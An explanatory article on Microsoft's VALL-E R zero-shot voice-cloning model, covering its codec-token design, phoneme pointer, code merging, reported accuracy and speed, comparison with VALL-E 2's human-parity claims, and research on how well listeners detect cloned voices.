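# VALL-E R: Microsoft's unreleased voice-cloning model of 2024

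## What VALL-E R is and what it set out to fix

VALL-E R is a research system for speech synthesis from Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It takes a text and a three-second recording of someone talking, and reads the text aloud in that person's voice. Bing Han, an intern at Microsoft Research Asia from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote the paper with Long Zhou, Shujie Liu, Furu Wei and six others. They posted it on 12 June 2024, and it later appeared in the programme of *Audio Imagination*, a workshop on generated speech and music held on 14 December that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

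Researchers call this task zero-shot text-to-speech. "Zero-shot" means that the speaker is not in the training data and nobody retrains the model for the new voice. All the information about the voice has to come from the short recording, called the voice prompt.

VALL-E R revises VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2023. VALL-E copied voices well, but it sometimes got the words wrong, and it was slow. In *VALL-E R*, Han, Zhou and colleagues set out to fix both problems. They added a pointer that keeps track of the model's place in the text, and they merged codes so that the slow part of the system has less to generate.

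VALL-E R is easy to confuse with VALL-E 2, a separate model that tries to fix the same predecessor with different methods. *VALL-E 2* (2024) appeared on 8 June 2024, four days before the VALL-E R paper, and seven of its nine authors worked on both models. The claim of "human parity", meaning scores at least as good as those of real recordings on stated tests, concerns VALL-E 2, and the overview on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page credits it to that model alone. The press stories were also about VALL-E 2. They include Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*, whose headline goes on to call the system too dangerous to release, and the story behind *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI risks.

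### Speech as a sequence of codes

Most synthesizers before VALL-E turned text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and then turned the spectrogram into a waveform. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced VALL-E, replaced the spectrogram with a sequence of whole numbers, or codes. A model can then predict the next code in a recording much as a language model predicts the next word in a text.

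The approach was attractive because language models had improved so much with more data. According to Wang and colleagues, the synthesizers of the time trained on at most 600 hours of speech, and they needed clean studio recordings. They performed much worse on voices outside the training set unless someone fine-tuned the model or built a separate network to describe the speaker. VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers. These recordings had no transcripts, so the team trained a speech recognizer to produce them, and accepted some noise and transcription errors in exchange for variety.

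Predicting raw audio directly would have been much harder, because digital audio typically stores each sample as one of 65,536 values and VALL-E uses 24,000 samples per second. VALL-E therefore relies on a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into codes. The codec is EnCodec, which Défossez, Copet and colleagues developed at Meta for ordinary audio compression (*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, 2022). Its encoder reduces each second of sound to 75 frames, one for every 320 samples. Each frame is a list of continuous numbers, which a quantizer replaces with codes. A decoder then turns the codes back into sound.

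The quantizer matches each frame to an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of typical frames, so that the entry's number can stand for the frame. This list can become too long to be practical. *SoundStream* (2021), which describes an earlier codec of the same kind, gives the example of 6,000 bits a second, the rate VALL-E uses. At 75 frames a second, each frame gets 80 bits, and a single codebook that used all 80 would need 2<sup>80</sup> entries, roughly a million billion billion.

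Residual vector quantization avoids this by coding in layers. The first codebook has only 1,024 entries. The quantizer picks the entry nearest to the frame, subtracts it, and passes the remainder, called the residual, to a second codebook of 1,024 entries. The process repeats through eight layers, and the system recovers the frame by adding up the eight chosen entries. In one dimension, this is much like giving a length of 7.38 metres as 7 metres, plus 40 centimetres, minus 2 centimetres.

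*Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives a codec's bit rate as the frame rate times the number of codes per frame times the bits per code. Each code is one of 1,024 possible values and so takes ten bits, which means EnCodec in this setting produces 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second.

The first of the eight layers does the most to determine the sound, and each later one matters less. According to Wang and colleagues, the early layers recover broad properties such as the speaker's identity, while the later ones add fine acoustic detail. VALL-E's design takes advantage of this difference.

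### From text to sound in VALL-E

Suppose a user wants ten seconds of speech. VALL-E first converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of the language. The word "ship" becomes three phonemes, *sh*, short *i* and *p*. EnCodec converts the voice prompt into codes, and a three-second prompt becomes 225 frames containing 1,800 codes in total. The user also has to provide a transcript of the prompt, and VALL-E puts the transcript's phonemes before those of the new text.

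The system now has to continue the recording, as though the speaker had read the opening words of a script and still had the rest to read. The first of VALL-E's two models receives the whole row of phonemes, followed by the prompt's codes from layer 1 only. It computes a probability for each of the 1,024 codes that could come next. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model is autoregressive, meaning that each code depends on the codes before it, so the system has to produce them in order, one at a time.

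A second model then fills in layers 2 to 8. It is non-autoregressive, meaning it produces all the frames in a layer at once. Its input is the phonemes, all eight layers of the voice prompt and the completed layers of the new speech. It runs seven times, once per layer, and each time the system takes the most probable code for every frame. EnCodec's decoder then turns the eight layers of codes into sound.

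For ten seconds of speech there are 750 frames with eight codes each, or 6,000 codes. The first model generates 750 of them one by one. The second generates the other 5,250 in seven passes. Wang and colleagues write the whole procedure as a product of probabilities:

$$p(\mathbf{C}\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{C}})=\prod_{t}p(c_{t,1}\mid \mathbf{c}_{<t,1},\tilde{\mathbf{C}}_{:,1},\mathbf{x})\;\prod_{j=2}^{8}p(\mathbf{c}_{:,j}\mid \mathbf{C}_{:,<j},\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{C}})$$

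Here **x** is the phoneme sequence, **C̃** is the codes of the voice prompt, and **C** is the codes of the new speech, while *t* indexes frames and *j* indexes layers. The first product has one factor per frame, while the second has seven however long the speech is.

Wang and colleagues say they kept a slow autoregressive model for layer 1 because people talk at very different speeds, which makes it hard to predict how many frames a given speaker would need for a given sentence. An autoregressive model doesn't need this prediction, since it continues until it produces an end marker. Layer 1 settles the length, so the remaining layers can then be filled in quickly.

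The same paper reports a test of what the first model, the autoregressive one, takes from the voice prompt. The team used a speaker-verification network that scores how alike two voices are, from −1 to 1. When they withheld the prompt from the first model but still gave it to the second, the score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrong words did not change. So layer 1 carries much of the voice, and the wording depends on the phonemes.

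### Skipped words, repeated words and silence

VALL-E's weak point was speaking the text accurately. Wang and colleagues reported that some words came out unclear, missing or doubled. Researchers usually measure such errors with the word error rate. A speech recognizer transcribes the audio, and they count the mistakes in the transcript as a percentage of the words in the intended text. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings, VALL-E's rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.2% for real recordings, which don't score zero because the recognizer itself makes mistakes.

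Most of the excess seems to come from the first model. When the team gave the second model the true layer-1 codes from a real recording and had it fill in the rest, the error rate was 2.8%.

VALL-E uses a transformer, a type of network that at each step computes a set of weights, called attention, over everything it has received so far, including the phonemes. A phoneme with a high weight strongly influences the next code. When a person reads aloud, their place in the text moves steadily from left to right. The weights should ideally do the same, but nothing in VALL-E forces them to. Wang and colleagues blamed the errors mainly on disordered attention and the lack of any constraint to correct it. Han and colleagues plotted VALL-E's attention and found it scattered.

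The speech recognizer that transcribed VALL-E's training audiobooks also identified the phoneme being spoken in each 30-millisecond slice. But before training, the team collapsed runs of the same phoneme into one, which kept the order of the sounds but removed their timing. The model therefore had to learn how the text lined up with the audio without that timing information.

Repetitive text shows the difficulty. Microsoft's demonstration page for VALL-E R includes a test sentence in which the word "howl" occurs five times in a row. After the third "howl", the recent audio sounds much as it did after the second, so a model that doesn't track its position in the text can easily stop too early or carry on too long.

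Random drawing makes matters worse. Liu, who worked on all three models, points out in the Microsoft article *VALL-E 2* that a wrong code is improbable at any one step but that there are many steps. As an invented example, if one draw in a thousand were bad, a passage of 750 draws would have a slightly better than even chance of containing at least one bad code. Because each code depends on the earlier ones, a bad one can throw off those that follow.

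One remedy is nucleus sampling, a standard method from text generation that ranks the codes by probability and draws only from the top of the list, down to the point where the probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, usually written top-p. A low threshold keeps out improbable codes, but it also tends to produce silence. During a pause, the most probable continuation is often more pause, and the excluded codes may include the ones that would start the next word.

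Several teams had this problem. Wang and colleagues had seen endless loops with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence overall, and chose random sampling partly for that reason. Han and colleagues found that VALL-E could get stuck in silence when they set top-p low. Song, Chen and colleagues, in their paper on ELLA-V, another attempt to improve on VALL-E, list endless silence alongside repeated, transposed and omitted sounds, and say the silence is worst when the system always takes the most probable code. Adjusting the sampling could trade one kind of failure for another, but it did not give the model a way to track its position in the text.

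### The cost of 750 steps

The second fault is that VALL-E is slow, almost entirely because of layer 1. When Han and colleagues timed it on ten seconds of speech, the autoregressive stage took about 10.1 seconds to generate that layer in 750 steps. The non-autoregressive stage produced seven times as many codes in 0.15 seconds. Overall, the system took slightly longer to generate the speech than a listener would take to hear it.

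Extra hardware does little to speed up a single request, because the steps have to happen in order. VALL-E's developers also couldn't simply reduce the number of steps, because it follows from EnCodec's rate of 75 frames a second. Meta's engineers chose that rate for compressing audio, without considering a model that would have to generate the frames one at a time. Chen, Liu and colleagues, who addressed the same problem in VALL-E 2, describe this fixed frame rate as one of VALL-E's two key limitations, along with unstable output.

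One solution was to drop the autoregressive stage. Wang and colleagues had suggested this for future work, and by 2024 several systems worked that way. Chen and colleagues objected that these systems need training data with the text aligned to the audio frame by frame, and that they fix the duration of the speech beforehand, which harms its rhythm and naturalness. Although this criticism came from a team with a competing design, the VALL-E R researchers also kept the autoregressive stage and looked for ways to shorten and steer it.

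The two faults also make each other worse. A user who gets a garbled sentence can generate several versions and keep the best. Chen and colleagues note that this helps with the instability, but it also multiplies the computation required by an already slow system. In *TacoLM*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace both problems to the basic design of such models, which generate speech step by step without explicitly matching the text to the audio.

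## How it keeps to the text and generates speech faster

VALL-E R keeps VALL-E's two-stage design. The pointer and the merging of codes both change how the slow, autoregressive model produces layer 1.

### Training with a phoneme for every frame

VALL-E's training data included the order of the phonemes but not their timing. Han and colleagues added the timing with a forced aligner, a tool that uses a recording and its transcript to mark where each phoneme starts and ends. The aligner looks up each word's pronunciation in a dictionary, then finds the boundaries that best fit the sound. The team used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a free program from 2016. It is the most widely used forced aligner, according to *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, by its developers McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026).

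With these boundaries, every frame gets a phoneme label. If a speaker takes 0.32 seconds to say "ship", the word covers 24 frames, and the labels might be nine of *sh*, seven of short *i* and eight of *p*. The first model trains on the codes and the labels at once. At each step it receives all the codes and labels so far, plus the full row of phonemes, and learns to predict the next code and the next label together. In the notation used earlier, with **a** for the labels, the probability is:

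$$p(\mathbf{c}_{:,1},\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t}p(c_{t,1},a_t\mid \mathbf{c}_{<t,1},\mathbf{a}_{<t},\mathbf{x})$$

The formula has no separate term for the voice prompt, because the opening of each recording serves as the prompt during training. The only other difference from the first product in VALL-E's formula is the label *a*, the phoneme that VALL-E R has to predict at every frame. Training corrects wrong predictions, which gives VALL-E R help that VALL-E lacked in tracking its position in the text.

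### The pointer

When VALL-E R generates new speech, there is no recording to align, so it has to produce the phoneme labels as it goes. If it could pick any label at any step, it could still lose its place. It therefore keeps a pointer to the current phoneme, which at each step can only stay where it is or move to the next phoneme.

The system chooses between the two with a random draw, like tossing a weighted coin. The weighting is

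$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(e)}$$

where *e* comes from the model's phoneme prediction. *VALL-E R* describes *e* as a probability, but the formula makes little sense on that reading. If *e* could only lie between 0 and 1, the result would always fall between 0.27 and 0.50, and the pointer could never be nearly certain to stay or nearly certain to move. The formula works much better if *e* is a raw score that can take any value. A score of −4 then gives a probability of 0.98, and a score of 4 gives 0.02.

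Treating *e* as a raw score is an interpretation, but the formula's history supports it. The method goes back to Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*. They computed a score called an "energy", passed it through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and used the result as the probability for a yes-or-no draw. *Monotonic Chunkwise Attention* (2017), which Han and colleagues cite, calls the same quantity an "unnormalized energy scalar", meaning a score that is not yet a probability. VALL-E R's formula reverses the sign used by Raffel and colleagues, so a higher score lowers the probability, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

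The ten seconds of speech that Han and colleagues used for timing contain 105 phonemes, and VALL-E R generates them in 375 steps. Each phoneme therefore takes about 3.6 steps, or 95 milliseconds, on average, and the pointer moves at roughly 28% of the steps. For the rhythm to sound natural, the score has to change from step to step, depending on the phoneme and on how much of it the system has already produced. If the chance of moving were always 28%, more than a quarter of the phonemes would last a single step of 27 milliseconds, and about one in 19 would last longer than a quarter of a second, whatever the sound.

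### What the pointer can and cannot guarantee

He, Deng and He (2019), in *Robust Sequence-to-Sequence Acoustic Modeling with Stepwise Monotonic Attention for Neural TTS*, set out three conditions for matching speech to text, each aimed at a particular kind of error:

- **Locality:** each piece of the output belongs to a single phoneme. This prevents the gibberish that results when a model spreads its attention over many phonemes at once.
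- **Monotonicity:** the position in the text never moves backwards, which prevents repeated words.
- **Completeness:** every phoneme gets at least one piece of the output, which prevents skipped words.

VALL-E R's pointer meets all three conditions. Raffel's original method met only the first two, because it could skip several phonemes in one step. Mutian He and colleagues limited each move to one phoneme. Han and colleagues take the three conditions from *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021), which lists this stepwise version as meeting all of them.

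He and colleagues also measured how much the limit matters by giving several versions of Tacotron 2, an earlier synthesizer, 292 long or strange sentences with 9,047 words in total. With its usual attention, the system turned 2,207 words into gibberish, repeated 79 and skipped 22. A version that could jump ahead but never go back repeated only 10 words but skipped 2,660. A version that could move at most one phoneme at a time turned 63 words into gibberish, repeated 37 and skipped 10. It could still make these errors because the team tested a softened form of the rule, which can blend neighbouring phonemes. The experiment used a system trained on one speaker, so it is good evidence for the rule but little evidence of how well VALL-E R applies it.

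The three conditions also apply only to the pointer. At each step the system still draws the code at random, so it can draw a bad code even when the pointer is on the right phoneme. A phoneme that gets just one step satisfies completeness but may be too short to hear. In the sentence with five "howls" in a row, the pointer makes the system work through all five in order, but whether a listener hears all five depends on the codes.

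The pointer should also help prevent endless silence. It can advance at every step, so a pause lasts only as long as the draws keep it in place.

### Copying another speaker's timing

Because the labels are explicit, a user can also supply them in advance. The user runs the forced aligner on a recording of someone else reading the text and gives VALL-E R the resulting sequence of labels. These labels determine how the pointer moves, and the first model generates codes to fit them. The generated speech follows the timing of the recording but still takes its voice from the voice prompt.

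Han and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the rhythm and intonation of the generated speech differed from a reference recording, using a distortion score in which lower is better. VALL-E scored 9.03. VALL-E R scored 8.55 when it chose its own timing and 7.82 when it received the reference timing. So the preset labels carry over part of the speaker's delivery, but most of the distortion remains. This is expected, because phoneme labels record how long each sound lasts but not its pitch or loudness.

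### The objection to forced alignment

All of this depends on the aligner, and some of VALL-E R's developers had doubts about aligners. In the VALL-E 2 paper, Chen and colleagues argue that forced alignment inevitably introduces errors, which may harm the generated speech. They add that it complicates the system and makes it harder to use more training data. They were criticising two other successors to VALL-E, but the argument also applies to VALL-E R. VALL-E 2 trains only on recordings and their transcripts.

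The aligner's errors are usually small. McAuliffe and colleagues compared its phoneme boundaries with hand-corrected ones in two collections of English speech. The current version was off by an average of 12 and 14 milliseconds, compared with 16 and 18 for version 1.0. An EnCodec frame lasts 13 milliseconds, so a typical boundary is off by about one frame. About 3% to 4% of boundaries were off by more than 50 milliseconds, which is enough to give a short phoneme entirely the wrong frames.

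Bad transcripts are a more serious problem, because the aligner treats the transcript as correct. McAuliffe and colleagues note that a missing word often causes only local errors, but that even a small mismatch can sometimes throw off the alignment of a whole recording. Large speech collections tend to have machine-made transcripts with many such mistakes. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ELLA-V*, handled difficult cases by discarding sentences with sounds that the Montreal Forced Aligner couldn't identify. Their system uses the alignment differently from VALL-E R, placing each phoneme in the sequence directly before its own codes. It can also cut off a phoneme that goes on for too long.

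The claim about scale looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Dang, Rao and colleagues trained their own aligner for *TADA* (2026) and ran it on about 900,000 hours of speech in eight languages, 15 times as much as VALL-E's training data. They also used the alignment to find bad transcripts, discarding recordings with a gap of more than three seconds between neighbouring pieces of text. Their system, from Hume AI, generates one block of sound for each piece of text, which keeps the two aligned. In their voice-cloning test, it produced no samples with more than 15% of the characters wrong, while three competing systems each produced between 17 and 41. *SwanVoice* (2026) also describes a purpose-built aligner, which works on whole words.

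Other recent systems support Chen and colleagues' argument that a model can do without an external aligner. *VOICESTAR* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each phoneme and each code a position, expressed as a fraction of its sequence's length. This encourages the model to match a code 40% of the way through the speech with phonemes about 40% of the way through the text. The match is only approximate, since people don't speak at a constant rate, but it gives the model a sensible starting point for learning the details. The system needs to know the total length of the speech in advance.

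Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, used the same method with 170,000 hours of speech in three languages, without converting the text to phonemes. When they switched off the progress signal in a model that had been trained with it, the share of wrong characters rose from 13% to 98%. This shows that the finished model relies on the signal, but a model that had never had it might well have learned to do without it.

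*Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (Lin and He, 2025) is closer to VALL-E R. Its model makes the same kind of stay-or-advance draw, but it learns the alignment during training instead of getting it from an aligner. It made fewer than half as many word errors as VALL-E with about a tenth of the parameters. Lin and He also replaced the codec, however, so the improvement can't be credited to the alignment alone.

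The system in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) takes a middle course, using a small aligner to guide the model during training but not when generating speech. Deliberately disturbing the aligner's output raised the word error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points, so moderate alignment errors need not do much harm, at least in that design.

*RobustSpeechFlow* (2026) still describes skipped and repeated speech as common, especially in long or unusual texts. It also describes methods that leave the alignment alone and instead train the model to prefer correct readings over faulty ones, or penalise it when a speech recognizer finds mistakes. VALL-E R's use of a forced aligner was reasonable, but later work has shown that there are alternatives.

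### Merging codes

VALL-E needs 750 slow steps to generate ten seconds of speech, and the pointer does not reduce that number. Han and colleagues reduced it by making each pair of neighbouring frames share a code in layer 1. This method, which they call codec merging, does not require retraining EnCodec.

Before layer 1 chooses its codes, the system replaces both frames in each pair with their average, so the quantizer picks the same entry for both. The system subtracts this entry from the two original frames, which still differ, and passes the remainders to layer 2 as usual. The later layers work at the full rate of 75 frames a second and can restore much of the difference between the two frames.

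Suppose that each frame is a single number, layer 1 can store only whole numbers, and layer 2 can store tenths from −0.5 to 0.5. Two neighbouring frames have the values 7.4 and 8.2. Without merging, layer 1 stores 7 and 8, and layer 2 stores the remainders, 0.4 and 0.2. With merging, the average is 7.8, so layer 1 stores 8 for both frames. The remainders are now −0.6 and 0.2. Layer 2 can store 0.2 exactly, but the closest it can get to −0.6 is −0.5, which leaves −0.1 for layer 3. Merging therefore leaves larger errors for the later layers to correct than EnCodec's designers intended, and some of the error may remain.

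To measure how much this reduces quality, Han and colleagues compressed and rebuilt real recordings, without generating any new speech. They scored the results with wideband PESQ, a standard algorithm that compares processed speech with the original and estimates how good it would sound to a listener. The maximum score is about 4.6.

| Layers merged | Wideband PESQ |
|---|---|
| None | 3.24 |
| Layer 1 | 3.17 |
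| All eight | 1.49 |

Merging layer 1 alone barely lowers the quality. When all eight layers share their codes, the two frames become identical and the quality collapses. In the example above, both would come out as roughly 7.8. Scores are only comparable within one test. *CLaM-TTS* (2024), which describes a competing system, gives EnCodec a PESQ of 2.59 at the same bit rate, and that differs from EnCodec's score here by far more than merging layer 1 changes it.

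For ten seconds of speech, the first model generates 375 codes instead of 750. The system writes each one twice, and the second model fills in layers 2 to 8 as before. Merging longer runs of frames would save more steps, but the pointer needs at least one step per phoneme. With groups of eight frames, there would be only 94 steps for the 105 phonemes in the timing example, so the system couldn't reach the end of the text.

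### How much time this saves

In Han and colleagues' own test, VALL-E took 10.27 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech, slightly slower than real time. VALL-E R took 3.67 seconds, which is 64% less and almost three times as fast as real time.

Halving the number of steps saves more than half the time, probably because of attention. At each step, the model compares the current position with everything before it, so later steps take more computation than early ones. *VALL-E R* describes this growth as exponential, but it is quadratic. A sequence twice as long needs about four times as much attention computation in total. Halving the steps would save roughly 75% of the time if attention were the only computation, and 50% if every step took equally long. The measured saving lies between the two.

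The size of the improvement also depends on which time for VALL-E is used as the baseline. Han and colleagues also quote 6.2 seconds, a figure they took from *CLaM-TTS*, which had copied it from the paper on Voicebox, a speech model from Meta. Against that figure, the cut is only 41%. The 64% figure is the better guide to what merging achieves, because Han and colleagues timed both systems themselves. But the gap between the two VALL-E times suggests that their version of VALL-E was slower than it could have been, or ran on slower hardware. For the same reason, VALL-E R's apparent lead over CLaM-TTS, which took 4.15 seconds, means little.

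VALL-E R takes 37.5 slow steps for each second of speech. CLaM-TTS already took only ten, a rate its developers chose to match the average number of phonemes per second in English, and Dang and colleagues' later system takes two or three. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Autoregressive Speech Synthesis with Dynamic Chunk-wise Prediction Policy*, left the codes unchanged and trained a model to predict several at once, with a small additional network setting how many to accept at each step. Their system ran up to 2.61 times faster than one that generated codes one at a time, and it made fewer word errors.

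## How accurate and how human the speech was

Han and colleagues trained VALL-E R on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobook readings, about a sixtieth of the data used for the original VALL-E. Both of its models are transformers with 12 processing layers. The team tested the system on clips of four to ten seconds, using three-second voice prompts.

VALL-E R was tested on two tasks. In the continuation task, it receives the first three seconds of a clip and has to speak the rest of the clip's text. In the new-sentence task, the voice prompt comes from one recording and the text from another. The second task is harder and closer to how someone would use the system.

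### Word errors

Microsoft's demonstration page describes VALL-E R as "approaching the WER of ground truth", where WER is the word error rate and "ground truth" means real recordings. This is a claim about getting the words right, not about sounding human. Han and colleagues' error rates, in percent, were:

| | Continuation | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.41 | – |
| Real recordings passed through EnCodec | 1.62 | – |
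| VALL-E | 2.37 | 5.48 |
| ELLA-V | 2.10 | 7.15 |
| VALL-E R | 1.58 | 3.18 |

The ELLA-V figures come from Han and colleagues' reproduction of that system, as quoted in *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduces MELLE, a later Microsoft system that generates spectrograms instead of codes. Han, Zhou, Liu and Wei worked on both VALL-E R and MELLE.

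The claim holds for continuation. VALL-E's error rate was 0.96 percentage points higher than that of real speech, while VALL-E R's was only 0.17 points higher. VALL-E R did about as well as real recordings that had been through EnCodec, which is probably near the limit for a system that relies on EnCodec's codes. Meng and colleagues got the same result with a second speech recognizer, which gave error rates of 2.32% for VALL-E R, 2.33% for the EnCodec copies and 2.15% for the originals.

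The claim is much weaker for new sentences. VALL-E R made 42% fewer errors than VALL-E, but its error rate was still about twice that of real speech. When Chen and colleagues retrained the plain VALL-E design on 50,000 hours of speech, its error rate on new sentences was 3.1%. This suggests that the pointer improved accuracy about as much as fifty times more training data would, though the comparison is rough because they used whole sentences as voice prompts.

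Comparing results from different papers is generally risky. For *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, Yang, Wang and colleagues ran one system on two commonly used selections of LibriSpeech clips. Its word error rate was 2.63% on the 40-clip selection and 4.22% on the 1,234-clip selection, a difference twice as large as VALL-E R's improvement over VALL-E in the continuation task. Han and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem because they tested the systems side by side. Three of the VALL-E R researchers, Han, Liu and Jinyu Li, also co-wrote the critique.

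### Where the improvement came from

Han and colleagues also tested VALL-E R without merged codes, and its error rate for continuation was 1.65%. The pointer and the phoneme labels it depends on therefore account for about nine tenths of the improvement over VALL-E. With merged codes, the rate was 1.58%. That difference is too small to show that merging makes the speech more accurate, but merging clearly does little harm.

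Alignment doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. ELLA-V also uses a forced aligner, but in Han and colleagues' reproduction it made more errors than VALL-E on new sentences. How a system uses the alignment seems to matter a great deal.

The pointer also helped prevent endless silence. VALL-E could get stuck generating silence at low top-p settings, which exclude improbable codes, but VALL-E R stayed stable at those settings.

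There is less evidence on repetitive text. Microsoft's page has five difficult sentences, one of which repeats "relentless" and later "meticulous" six times in a row each. Visitors can compare recordings of VALL-E and VALL-E R reading them, but the developers chose the examples and the page gives no error counts. Counting mistakes over a large set of such sentences, as Mutian He and colleagues did for Tacotron 2, would measure how often VALL-E R still drops or repeats a word.

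### How close the voice was

A voice-cloning model has to sound like the person in the prompt as well as get the words right. Han and colleagues measured the resemblance with a speaker-similarity score, and three systems in their comparison, including VALL-E R, got between 0.974 and 0.975. Taken at face value, these scores mean that all three copied voices almost perfectly.

More likely, the score is too coarse. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If the network gives most speech similar lists, even noticeably different voices will score close to 1, and differences between systems will show up only in the third decimal place.

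Meng and colleagues scored VALL-E R's audio with a different network, and the results were far less flattering:

| | Continuation | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.668 | 0.779 |
| Real recordings passed through EnCodec | 0.593 | 0.710 |
| VALL-E (60,000 hours) | 0.508 | 0.580 |
| MELLE (960 hours) | 0.480 | 0.591 |
| VALL-E R (960 hours) | 0.363 | 0.365 |

Wang and colleagues' VALL-E scored 0.236 when they withheld the voice prompt from its first model. VALL-E R's score of 0.365 is closer to that than to VALL-E's normal score.

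Meng and colleagues blame the alignment, which they say made ELLA-V and VALL-E R more accurate but significantly reduced similarity. Their figures don't establish this, because VALL-E had over sixty times as much training data as VALL-E R, and more voices to learn from. The smaller version of MELLE, trained on the same 960 hours as VALL-E R, shows that a shortage of data needn't lower the score this much, but it differs from VALL-E R in almost every other respect. A fair test would train one system with and without the pointer on the same data.

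This second network's scores are imperfect too. According to Yang and colleagues, background noise, recording equipment and even word choice can affect such scores. The networks are trained to tell speakers apart, not to judge how similar two voices sound to a person. Above a certain level, a higher score reflects little audible difference. Still, the gap between 0.365 and 0.779 is large and gives good reason to doubt the near-perfect scores in the original paper.

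### What listeners thought

Han and colleagues also asked people to rate the speech. The mean opinion score was 4.22 for real recordings, 4.02 for VALL-E R and 3.96 for VALL-E. The margins of error overlap, so these ratings don't show that listeners preferred VALL-E R to VALL-E.

A comparative test, in which listeners rate one version against another, gave similar results. Real speech scored 0.33 points higher than VALL-E, and VALL-E R scored 0.07 points higher than VALL-E, so VALL-E R closed about a fifth of the gap to real speech.

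This gain is modest next to the improvement in word errors, but the pointer does nothing to make a voice warmer or its intonation more natural. VALL-E R sounded roughly as good as VALL-E while making fewer mistakes and taking much less time. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the speech was indistinguishable from a person's.

### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

Chen and colleagues trained VALL-E 2 on 50,000 hours of audiobooks and made two changes to VALL-E's design.

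The first change, repetition-aware sampling, is meant to avoid both improbable codes and endless silence. At each step the system draws a code from the most probable candidates. If that code already makes up more than a tenth of the ten most recent codes, the system discards it and draws again from the full list. During ordinary speech, the system keeps to the probable candidates. During a long pause the same codes keep recurring, so the system draws from the full list, which can end the pause. Unlike VALL-E R's pointer, this method doesn't track the position in the text.

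The second change is to group the codes, so that the autoregressive model predicts two, four or eight neighbouring codes in a single step. Each frame in a group can have its own code, unlike VALL-E R's merged frames, which have to share one. With single codes or pairs, VALL-E 2 had a word error rate of 1.5% on new sentences, compared with 1.6% for real speech. With groups of eight, the rate rose to 4.2%.

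Chen and colleagues define human parity as scoring better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They say their conclusion applies only to the two collections they tested, LibriSpeech and VCTK (sentences read by 108 English speakers with various accents).

The LibriSpeech naturalness test used 40 cases, each from a different speaker, and 20 native speakers of American English as raters. On a scale from −3 to 3, VALL-E 2 scored 0.033 higher than real speech. If every rater judged every case, that is a net advantage of about 26 points over 800 judgements. The paper gives no margin of error. This score is for the version that generates one code at a time, which needs as many slow steps as VALL-E. The faster version, which generates codes in pairs, scored 0.167 below real speech.

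Meng and colleagues later ran their own listening test, again with one LibriSpeech clip from each of 40 speakers. This time VALL-E 2 came out slightly below real speech. One difference was the reference audio. Meng and colleagues used the original recordings, while Chen and colleagues had converted them to a higher sampling rate. The table shows how much the naturalness scores varied, with real speech at zero in each test:

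| Test | VALL-E | VALL-E 2, single codes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LibriSpeech | −0.268 | +0.033 |
| Chen and colleagues, VCTK, 3-second prompt | +0.028 | +0.207 |
| Chen and colleagues, VCTK, 5-second prompt | +0.144 | +0.079 |
| Chen and colleagues, VCTK, 10-second prompt | +0.094 | +0.117 |
| Meng and colleagues, LibriSpeech | −0.912 | −0.085 |

The VCTK results are weak evidence of human parity. VALL-E, the model whose faults prompted this work, was also rated more natural than real speech on that test, and with a five-second prompt it scored better than VALL-E 2.

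VALL-E 2 also fell short of the paper's definition on VCTK. Listeners never rated its voice as more similar to the speaker's than a real recording was, and its best result was a tie at 4.47, with three-second prompts and pairs of codes. With ten-second prompts, real speech scored 4.74 and the two versions of VALL-E 2 scored 3.95 and 4.26.

On LibriSpeech, however, real speech got a lower similarity rating (4.13) than VALL-E (4.45) or VALL-E 2 (4.61). Listeners were comparing each clip with the voice prompt, and people vary their delivery from one recording to the next. A model that imitates the prompt closely can therefore score higher than the real speaker without sounding more human.

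The word error rate has a similar weakness. When Chen and colleagues generated each clip five times with plain VALL-E and kept the best version, the rate on new sentences fell to 0.8%, half that of real speech. A speech recognizer can make fewer errors on synthetic speech than on a real reading, so a low rate is weak evidence that speech sounds natural. Yang and colleagues cite work in which training a system directly for a low word error rate made its speech monotonous.

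They also object that good systems now score so close to the top of the scale that listener ratings no longer separate them, and that researchers often don't report how they chose and instructed their listeners. Opinion scores from different studies aren't comparable, so VALL-E R's 4.02 can't be set against the 4.08 that Meng and colleagues' listeners gave VALL-E 2 unless the same people rate both systems.

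### Whether people can tell a clone from a real voice

A more direct approach is to ask listeners whether a clip is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) did this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using clones of 220 people made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

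Another 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time, so the listeners weren't saying yes to everything.

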